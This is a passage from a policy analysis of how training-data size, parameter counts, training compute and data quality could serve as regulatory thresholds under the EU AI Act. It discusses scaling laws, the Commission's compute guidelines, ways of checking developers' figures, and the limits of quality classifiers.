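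Better methods can also get more from the same data. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. They used much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by slightly shrinking the parameters throughout training, and they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss. In a test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than standard training did with 73 billion.

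All these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. The case for recording unique tokens separately from total tokens seen in training is stronger. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a formula that treats dataset size and length of training as separate variables. In 16 of 18 tests, it predicted the results of runs with more compute or data better than competing formulas did.

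### The EU's size bands

The AI Act requires providers to summarize their models' training content. Since August 2025, they have had to follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), even if their models are open-source. They choose one of three size bands for each kind of data.

| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
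|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The middle band for text covers a ten-thousandfold range. By the formula above, the penalty for limited data falls from 1.06 to 0.037 across this range, so the band contains nearly all the improvement that more data can bring. The next table shows where several open models would fall, if their reported figures are a fair guide to dataset size.

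| Model | Reported training tokens | Text band |
|---|---|---|
| Metis-1.6 (2026) | 0.8 trillion | Middle |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 8.2 trillion | Middle |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion | Highest |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 15 trillion | Highest |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | Highest |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | Highest |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | Highest |

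The token count for A.X K2, from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), includes synthetic text. GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, would share the middle band with A.X K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports almost the same token count for a trillion-parameter model as for the small Llama model from the year before. The highest band therefore includes both a small model from 2024 and some of the largest open models of 2026, and it would be almost useless for identifying frontier models.

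The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and the European Commission kept the dataset size ranges broad to protect trade secrets. It did not design them for use under Annex XIII, so an official who wanted to use dataset size there would have to request the exact figure from the provider.

Several of the template's counting rules would also cause problems if a threshold used them. Providers estimate the size of the data after filtering and before training, which suggests that they should count unique tokens and ignore repeats. The developer in the earlier example would then report 3 trillion tokens and choose the middle band, although it trained its model on 12 trillion, counting repeats. The summary also covers post-training data, but the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning don't exist before training, so they probably don't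 count. Providers may exclude "dynamic datasets" from the estimate or use a different unit, and they don't have to name their tokenizer.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model reports only the data it added. If it trained Kimi K2 on another 6 trillion tokens, it could choose the middle band even though the model had been trained on more than 21 trillion tokens in total. It would have to name the original model, so a reader could look up how much data that model was trained on.

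### Who can check the figure

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can download it and count the tokens. If the developer publishes only the model, outsiders can't determine the count from the size of its files, which is the same whether the model was trained on a billion tokens or 30 trillion. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages from its training data, which proves that the dataset included those passages but doesn't reveal its total size.

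An outsider who knows a model's training compute and active parameter count can estimate how many tokens the model processed in training. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the estimate is the compute divided by six times the active parameter count. The estimate does not distinguish new text from repeated text, and a cloud company's records of chip use would not show how many times the developer reused its data.

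A developer's own records can show how many times a model went through its dataset. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the models Metis-1.6 Logos and Praxis, gives their dataset as exactly 804,755,808,835 tokens in 806 files. It also gives a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Praxis took 191,870 training steps. If each step covered 4,194,304 tokens (2^22, a plausible choice because developers often use powers of two), the model saw about 804.76 billion tokens, which matches a single pass almost exactly. An inspector who knew the actual number of tokens per step could therefore distinguish one pass from four. The hash would not prove that the developer trained the model on these files and no others. For that, the inspector would need the training logs and some assurance that they were genuine.

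Developers of open models usually disclose how much training data they used, but not what it contained. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 open releases against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Developers disclosed the size of the data for 37 releases, including 23 of the 27 for which they had published the weights but little else about development. Only two releases met the criterion for training compute, and only three included an adequate breakdown of the data by subject.

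Newer versions are not reliably better documented. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, Islam and Zaman's total score fell 11 times and rose six times. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 over its last four releases. The summary table in the model card for *Kimi K3*, a successor to Kimi K2, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and the size of its image-processing component, but not the number of training tokens.

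Developers of closed models disclose less about their training data. OpenAI published the number of training tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) notes that the company has not made the training data public for its later models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

Providers were slow to publish the summaries the EU requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search had found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The Commission could not yet enforce the requirement then, but a provider that fails to publish an adequate summary now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

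## Whether parameters and data size add anything to training compute

A language model's training compute is roughly six times its parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. Developers balance parameters and data differently, so models with similar training compute can differ a hundredfold in size. Parameter count and data size therefore add some information about capability, though less than one might expect, even if a regulator already knows the compute. Some researchers disagree and argue that compute alone is enough. The two numbers are more useful for estimating what a model costs to run and checking whether a developer has reported its compute correctly.

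### Six operations per parameter per token

Kaplan and colleagues derive the formula by counting the arithmetic operations in a transformer. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token.

Training also needs a backward pass, in which the program works from the error at the end of the model back towards the start. At each matrix it makes two calculations. One finds how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and the other finds how it would change with each number that entered the matrix, which the program needs for the layer before. Each calculation takes about two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens

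C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports 3.14 × 10^23 because OpenAI used the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25.

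Most of the difference comes from attention. The formula counts only arithmetic that involves parameters, but attention also compares each token with earlier ones, and that work grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan's derivation, it adds a share equal to the text length divided by twelve times the model's width. For GPT-3, with texts of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, the share is 1.4%. At the same width, texts of 131,000 tokens would add nearly 90%. Texts of that length made up about 5% of Llama's training.

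The European Commission's guidelines misstate Kaplan's condition by replacing the model's width with its parameter count. They allow the formula for a dense transformer (one that is not a mixture of experts) if the parameter count is well above one twelfth of the text length. Any billion-parameter model meets that condition unless its texts approach 12 billion tokens. A small model with a width of 2,048 and texts of 131,000 tokens would also meet it, but attention would take more than five times as much arithmetic as the formula gives. The provider would then have to do a fuller calculation, because the guidelines require estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

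### The argument that compute is enough

Parameter count and data size are redundant if a regulator who already knows a model's training compute learns nothing more about its capability from them. Heim and Koessler make the best-known case that they are largely redundant.

1. Compute already reflects both numbers, because training takes more operations if there are more parameters or more tokens.
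2. Developers can be expected to choose the compute-optimal ratio of parameters to data.
3. For a given architecture, compute therefore implies the number of parameters and, less directly, the amount of data.

The formula alone cannot establish this, since it is one equation with two unknowns. A run of 10^25 operations could train 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens or a trillion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal ratio supplies a second equation. At 20 tokens per parameter, the figure from the Chinchilla experiments, D is 20N and compute is 120N², so

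N = √(C / 120).

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations then implies a model with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. California's threshold of 10^26 implies about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

Heim and Koessler call this part of their analysis preliminary, and their conclusion assumes that developers split their compute optimally. Even then, compute gives only an approximate parameter count and dataset size. For a budget of about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 280 billion parameters and 7.1 trillion tokens by one method, but 175 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens by another. The second recommendation relied on the faulty constants described earlier, and correcting them narrows the gap.

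If developers did choose the compute-optimal ratio, the argument would mostly work. The evidence is that they usually don't.

### What developers do instead

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists three models with nearly identical training compute, between 5.46 × 10^23 and 5.63 × 10^23 operations. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, Google's LaMDA has 137 billion and Chinchilla has 70 billion. The compute-optimal rule gives about 68 billion for each, which is close to Chinchilla's actual size, as expected, but only about half of LaMDA's and a quarter of Gopher's.

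Those older models had too many parameters for their data, but most newer ones have far fewer than the rule predicts. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual training dataset, estimates the compute of several recent open models with the 6ND formula. The next table combines some of its estimates with those for the models above, and shows what someone would infer from the compute alone.

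| Model | Training compute | Implied parameters | Real parameters | Implied tokens | Real tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 51 billion | 175 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| Gopher | 5.5 × 10^23 | 67 billion | 280 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 5.6 × 10^23 | 68 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 563 billion | 405 billion | 11 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
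| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 77 billion | 8 billion | 1.5 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 56 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 36 trillion |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the inferred parameter count and dataset size are both wrong by a factor of more than thirty. Its developer trained it with slightly more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3, although it has only about a hundredth as many parameters. Heim and Koessler assume that developers minimise the cost of training alone, so they leave out the savings in running costs that make overtraining worthwhile.

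For mixture-of-experts models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using its total of 671 billion parameters by mistake gives 6.0 × 10^25. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two figures, so the mistake would bring the model under the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The same is true of Arcee's Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The correct figure is 1.3 × 10^24, and the mistaken one is 4.1 × 10^25.

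The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the working document behind the draft threshold, said that providers should count active parameters. The final guidelines instead say "total number of model parameters". They limit the formula to some dense models, where the two counts are the same, so providers of mixture-of-experts models have no ready-made formula and might use the wrong count.

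No ratio can convert training compute into the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. A developer can double the number of experts without changing how many process each token, which nearly doubles the total parameter count but hardly changes the compute. A statute that mentions parameters most likely means the total, so compute cannot replace the parameter count for the many leading models that use this design.

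Similarly, when a model trains on repeated data, its compute no longer indicates the size of its dataset. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Its compute of roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations counts every repetition, even though, by the formula for repeated data in the previous section, the 10 trillion tokens were equivalent to less than 1 trillion fresh ones.

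Post-training adds compute that may not involve any collected data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains how to count it for a common kind of reinforcement learning. The model generates an attempt, at 2N operations per token, and then trains on it, at 6N, for a total of 8N per token. The total is 10N if the developer also runs each attempt through a fixed reference model for comparison. The Commission's guidelines appear to count both generation and training, since they include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discards.

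Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 operations, and then uses the same number again for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 crosses the EU threshold. Someone who divided this total by six times the parameter count would conclude that the model had trained on 20 trillion tokens, twice the real amount.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model, apart from one small robotics model, whose fine-tuning used more than about 14% as much compute as its main training run. In April 2025, the AI Office still considered the main run to account for the vast majority of total training compute. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share, it becomes harder to tell from a single compute figure how the developer made the model.

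### Whether the difference shows in capability

Training compute often isn't enough to determine a model's parameter count, but the count could still add nothing to an estimate of capability if models trained with equal compute were equally capable whatever their size. The corrected Chinchilla formula can be used to test this. The table gives its predictions for four combinations of parameter count and data size that each use 10^25 operations.

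| Parameters | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 trillion | 0.58 trillion | 0.2 | 1.944 |
| 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 20 | 1.912 |
| 144 billion | 11.5 trillion | 80 | 1.915 |
| 29 billion | 58 trillion | 2,000 | 1.947 |

Halving the parameter count from the compute-optimal level and doubling the data raises the loss by only 0.003, about as much as cutting the compute by a fifth. Heim and Koessler are therefore nearly right for moderate departures from the optimal ratio, even though their assumption is wrong. At a tenth of the compute-optimal size, the loss rises by 0.036, and a compute-optimal model trained with about a sixth of the compute would match it. That rise is larger than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose test scores clearly differed. The predictions in the table are extrapolated from much smaller training runs, and the last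 row is the least certain because nobody is known to have trained a model on 58 trillion tokens.

Parameter count therefore adds information about capability beyond training compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is extreme, but a higher count can indicate either more or less capability. Gopher's extra parameters were a sign of weakness relative to other models with equal compute, because it had too little data. Among today's overtrained models, the larger of two with equal compute is probably the stronger. A law that required both a minimum compute and a minimum parameter count would mistakenly treat size as a sign of capability in every case. A regulator would do better to look at the ratio, which requires knowing both the token and parameter counts, or one of them and the compute.

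The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model is more consistently informative. It is the clearest case of parameter count predicting a difference in capability that training compute does not. In Li's test of obscure facts, scores followed total parameters more closely than active ones. Two models with the same active parameters and the same number of training tokens have the same training compute, but the one with more experts would probably answer more factual questions correctly.

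### The billion-parameter model and 10^23 operations

The Commission's own threshold for general-purpose models depends on developers *not* choosing the compute-optimal ratio. To turn the billion parameters of Recital 98 into a compute figure, the Commission had to decide how much data counts as "a large amount". With a billion parameters, 10^23 operations correspond to

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13,

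or about 17 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model of that size needs only 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The Commission's threshold is more than 800 times higher.

The Commission based its figure on what developers were doing. It estimated that eight widely used models with 0.6 billion to 3.8 billion parameters took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. For six of the language models, it also gave the number of training tokens, which ranged from 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion. All six were overtrained, with between about 870 and 60,000 tokens per parameter.

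The AI Office arrived at the draft threshold of 10^22 by applying the same reasoning to different models. It looked at four, including a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations and a 1-billion-parameter model trained with 3 × 10^21. The final guidelines omit these two. According to a footnote, academic groups or other non-commercial developers had trained the low-compute examples purely for research, so they did not represent the models that the Act should cover. The threshold therefore rose tenfold mainly because of a decision about which developers to regulate.

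Pairing a billion parameters with 10^23 operations is a reasonable description of commercial practice in 2025. It is much less reliable as a conversion rate, because how much data counts as "large" depends on the size of the model. A billion-parameter model crosses the threshold only after 17 trillion tokens, a 10-billion-parameter model after 1.7 trillion, and a 100-billion-parameter model after 170 billion, about half of what GPT-3 was trained on.

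### Running costs and spread

Unlike training compute, parameter count determines what someone needs to run a trained model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, but a compute-optimal model with the same training compute would have 77 billion parameters.

| | Llama 3, 8 billion | Compute-optimal model, 77 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
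| Predicted loss | 2.02 | 1.97 |
| Operations to process one token | 16 billion | 155 billion |
| Size of the parameters at 16 bits each | 16 gigabytes | 155 gigabytes |
| Size at 4 bits each | 4 gigabytes | 39 gigabytes |

At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model fits easily on one 40-gigabyte A100 chip. The larger model's parameters would almost fill two 80-gigabyte chips, and running it takes additional memory. At 4 bits, the smaller model could run on an ordinary laptop. A compute threshold does not distinguish between the two models, but if their developers published both, far more people could run the smaller one.

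In a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameter count largely determines the compute per token, while the total count determines how much memory the model needs. DeepSeek-V3 does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 37 billion parameters, so it is fairly cheap to run for a company with many users. But all 671 billion parameters have to be stored, which takes about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, so most individuals lack the hardware to run it.

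How far a model can spread affects the risk from misuse, particularly when the developer publishes the weights and cannot take them back. If two models are equally capable, the one with *fewer* parameters may deserve more concern because it costs less to run and so can spread further. Laws that mention parameter counts have so far treated only a high count as a reason to regulate. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the number of parameters as a criterion without specifying a high or low count, so the Commission could consider either. Data size adds nothing here, since the amount of training data does not affect the cost of running a model.

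### Two ways to measure compute

The two numbers are also useful for checking a developer's compute figure. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate compute. The parameter-based method is the 6ND formula with active parameters. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation.

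Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice, typically 20% to 60% when training language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months.

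The AI Office estimated the training compute of one example model by two methods. The model has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, which gives 1.98 × 10^22 operations by the parameter-based method. The developer's documentation implied about 35,000 hours of A100 time at 56% utilisation, which gives 2.1 × 10^22 by the hardware-based method. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods give similar results when all the information is available, and usually agree within a factor of two when some of it has to be guessed.

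Hardware records capture every operation, whatever training technique the developer used. But they don't distinguish operations that count towards a legal total from those that don't if both ran on the same chips at the same time. They also omit work done on someone else's hardware, such as generating synthetic data that the developer buys from another company. The compute estimate also depends on the numerical format, because a chip's peak speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits is halved.

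Developers can use the parameter-based method before training starts, and can use it to count the operations in each stage of training separately. But it can expose trade secrets, and it becomes complicated when training involves several models or very long texts. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation, mainly because it is simpler and reveals less, and would use the parameter-based method as a check. They suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and treat a more than tenfold difference between them as evidence that something is wrong. The Commission's guidelines let providers choose either method.

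This kind of check reveals a problem in the guidelines. The Commission used the hardware-based method for its "Model H", which has a billion parameters. It calculated 6.5 × 10^23 operations from 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the 6ND formula, a billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. Model H is probably Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which Meta reported the same number of chip-hours. *UberWeb* gives 9 trillion training tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 operations for that model. The Commission's estimate is twelve times as large, and the threshold for a general-purpose model falls between the two.

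Low utilisation could explain only part of the gap, since utilisation would have to be about 4% to explain all of it. Meta trained the model partly on the outputs of larger models, so the reported hours may include time spent running them. Someone with only the hardware-based figure would not have noticed the discrepancy.

Checking reported compute against parameter count and data size works best for open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters. A developer that wants to understate its compute must also understate the number of training tokens, and keep both figures consistent with its chip records and electricity use. With a closed model, the developer supplies every number and can make them agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures would not expose outright fraud, and recommend other evidence such as cloud companies' records. The method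 is also too coarse for close cases. A developer could use 1.5 × 10^25 operations and report 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, and the gap would be within the normal disagreement between the two methods.

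## Why data quality matters and is hard to measure

Models with the same parameter count, number of training tokens and training compute can differ widely in capability because their developers chose different text. In experiments that vary only the dataset, switching to a better one typically improves capability about as much as using two to five times the compute. Annex XIII of the AI Act allows the European Commission to consider data quality, but researchers have no standard way to measure it. The measures that best predict capability require training and testing a model, which a proxy is meant to make unnecessary.

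Training compute does not measure data quality, because a model does the same arithmetic on a token of spam as on a token from a physics textbook. Heim and Koessler consider data quality crucial but say it lacks "objective or standardized measurement methods".

### What quality can mean

People use the word for several different properties of a dataset:

- accuracy, meaning that the text is intact and true;
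- information density, or how much each token teaches (a clear account of photosynthesis has more than a page of menus and cookie notices);
- diversity of subjects, styles and languages;
- a lack of duplicates;
- fit to a task, as when a developer of a coding model collects code;
- representativeness and freedom from bias.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires datasets for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and it requires providers to look for biases. These requirements protect the people a system affects. Under Annex XIII, data quality is instead evidence that a model may be powerful, and a dataset could easily satisfy Article 10 and still produce a weak model.

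The properties can also conflict. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that filters meant to keep good text may remove well-written text in dialect or colloquial language. Such a filter might raise a model's test scores while making its training data less representative.

### Experiments that change only the data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed to isolate the effect of data. The researchers extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. At each of five scales, they fixed the architecture, parameter count, number of training tokens and training code, so that only the choice of text varied. They tested each model on up to 53 tasks.

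Models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 276 billion tokens, scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU depending on which version of the quality filter was used to select their training data. Random guessing scores 25%. The best filter was used to build DCLM-Baseline, which was compared with FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset.

| Dataset | MMLU after 138 billion tokens | MMLU after 276 billion tokens |
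|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 38.3% | 50.8% |

DCLM-Baseline gave a slightly higher score with half the compute. To check whether leaked test questions explained its success, the researchers removed the overlaps they could find and trained again. The score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

FineWeb-Edu was itself a large improvement on earlier datasets. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model rate web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Filtering with the classifier reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on the filtered data needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the MMLU score of a model trained on Matrix, another open dataset. MMLU consists of exam questions, so it probably favours data filtered for educational value.

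A compute multiplier makes such gains easier to compare. If dataset A has a multiplier of 2 over dataset B, a developer using A needs half the compute to reach the same score. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues estimated multipliers from more than 500 models trained with roughly 10^19 to 10^22 operations. Their method selects web pages that resemble the practice questions of chosen tests. Across ten common tests, it had a multiplier of 4.7 over lightly filtered web text, and of 1.8 or 2.5 over DCLM-Baseline's filter, depending on the pool of pages. On individual tests, the multiplier over lightly filtered text ranged from 1.8 to 10.4.

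If a multiplier of 4.7 held at larger scales, a model trained with 2.1 × 10^24 operations on the best data would match one trained with 10^25 operations on lightly filtered text, but only the second would meet the AI Act's presumption. The gap between leading developers is probably smaller, since all of them filter their data. Nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of data near 10^25 operations.

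Heim and Koessler cite *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers, as evidence that good data can make up for a small dataset. The paper's model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and about 7 billion tokens of training data, including textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved about half the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, and beat much larger open models. Critics suspected contamination because many of the exercises looked like the test problems. The researchers tested for this in the paper by removing more than 40% of the exercises, choosing those most similar to the test problems, and retraining the model. It still beat StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters.

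This is a good reply to the charge that phi-1 had memorised the answers. It doesn't show that the model was good at programming in general, since the remaining exercises still trained it on short Python functions. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for GPT-3.5, so some of the apparent gain from data quality came from distillation.

### Quality in scaling laws

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term, Q, to the Chinchilla formula:

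L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ).

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards zero as the data gets worse. To fit the formula, the researchers took up to 10 billion tokens of web text and replaced half the tokens in some documents with random ones. Q was the share of documents left unchanged. They trained 63 small language models and found that β was about 0.396 and γ about 0.401.

They interpret the low value of γ as a sign that models tolerate moderate corruption. But β is almost as low, so reducing quality hurts a model about as much as a proportional reduction in data. By their formula, a dataset with half its documents corrupted is about as useful as a clean one half its size.

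An inspector could estimate the share of garbled pages in a real dataset by reading a sample. But most differences between web pages are subtler, and the experiment gives no value of Q for dull or shallow pages.

In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used real differences in quality between web pages. They ranked 3.7 trillion tokens by the average score of two quality classifiers, divided them into six bands and trained 27 models on different mixtures. Their formula predicted the loss of larger models and new mixtures, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. A curve based on compute alone underestimated the loss when the best text in a mixture was repeated many times.

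Repetition can even make higher-scoring text produce a worse result. In one of their comparisons, the mixture with more top-scoring text repeated it about 16 times and finished with a higher loss than a mixture that repeated it about 10 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports a similar effect. After 30 billion tokens, a model trained on the top 1% of pages had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for one trained on the next 9%. A high average score is therefore a poor guide unless the regulator also knows how much unique text there was.

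The best filter also depends on the training compute. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that a developer should keep the top 3% of pages when training with 10^20 operations but about 30% with 10^23. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. They compared training on 670 million tokens of raw web text with training on five filtered versions. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions than with the raw text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the raw text. After enough training, even adding documents with their words in random order helped.

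Scarcity is part of the explanation, since the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens and the models had to train on them many times. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on raw text would overtake training on the output of one standard filter at around 10^30 operations, ten thousand times California's threshold. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile for current models, but a quality score means little unless it specifies an amount of compute.

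### The circularity of quality scores

Most large-scale quality scores come from a classifier, which developers build in roughly this way:

1. They choose examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles, or ask a large model to rate a sample of pages.
2. They train a small, cheap model to recognise similar text.
3. They score every page with it and keep those above a cut-off.

How well a quality filter works depends heavily on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on Wikipedia and another on a mixture of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply. Each classifier kept the 10% of pages it rated highest. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, the Wikipedia filter led to an average score of 35.7 and the other to 41.0. Few people would have guessed that instructions and Reddit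 posts would be more useful examples than encyclopedia articles, and the researchers found out by training models and testing them.

*MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for phones and laptops, explicitly uses the same reasoning. It assumes that text which improves a model is also good for training a quality classifier, so "high quality" comes to mean similar to text that raised test scores.

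The size of a filtered dataset also depends on the cut-off score. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens with a minimum score of 3 out of 5, but 5.4 trillion with a minimum of 2.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether the classifiers used to filter training data really measure quality. They reasoned that if one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling it, but not when they ranked real web pages with a classifier. They conclude that filtering with a classifier raises a model's test scores mainly by removing bad pages, and that the classifier's score is closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

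A change of style alone can raise a score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from being rejected to being accepted. A provider could reverse this method to make good data look mediocre to a regulator.

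Testing the finished model directly avoids these problems, but the result depends on the choice of test. Mizrahi and colleagues selected training data for one test at a time and trained 7-billion-parameter models with equal compute. In HellaSwag, one of the tests, a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Data selected for | MMLU score | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|
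| MMLU | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 61.5% |

Which dataset is better depends on the tests used. Text selected for ten common tests as a group gave the best average score on those ten, but on a separate set of 39 tests it ranked below both DCLM-Baseline and text selected for those 39.

This creates a problem for Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. If good data means data that produces capable models, the Commission has to know how capable the model is before it can apply the annex's data quality criterion. It could train a model on the data and test it, but once the provider's model exists, testing that model under the annex's separate benchmark criterion would be more informative.

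An inspector can measure some properties of a dataset, such as the number of duplicates or garbled pages, without training a model. But these measurements are weak predictors of capability once the developer has done the basic cleaning. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline both consist of filtered web text, yet models trained on them scored more than 13 points apart on MMLU.

### How the Commission could assess quality

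The words "quality or size" allow the Commission to consider size alone. If it also wants to assess quality, the easiest evidence to obtain is a filtering record. This would list the sources, each filter and its cut-off, the share of text kept, the method for removing duplicates and how many times the model was trained on each part. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends that researchers report much of this, because datasets with equal token counts can differ in redundancy, diversity, noise and relevance. Developers need most of these records for their own work, so the main burden is on officials' time.

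The record shows effort more clearly than results. Both classifiers described above kept the top 10% of pages, so "we kept the best tenth" would have been true of both the good dataset and the much worse one. A list of respected sources can also mislead. When Li and colleagues mixed Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code into DCLM-Baseline, the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same additions improved weaker datasets.

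A small reference model gives better evidence of capability. The Commission would draw a random sample of the provider's data, train a model on it with a fixed recipe, and compare the result with models trained the same way on public datasets. *DataComp-LM* reports the compute needed at several model sizes. The last column shows the correlation between ten datasets' scores at each size and their scores at 6.9 billion parameters, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

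| Parameters | Tokens needed | Hours on one H100 chip | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | n/a |

At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, one run would cost between about $80 and $11,000. The smallest model needs less than a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token dataset. This approach also avoids part of the circularity, because the Commission could do the runs while the provider's large model is still in training.

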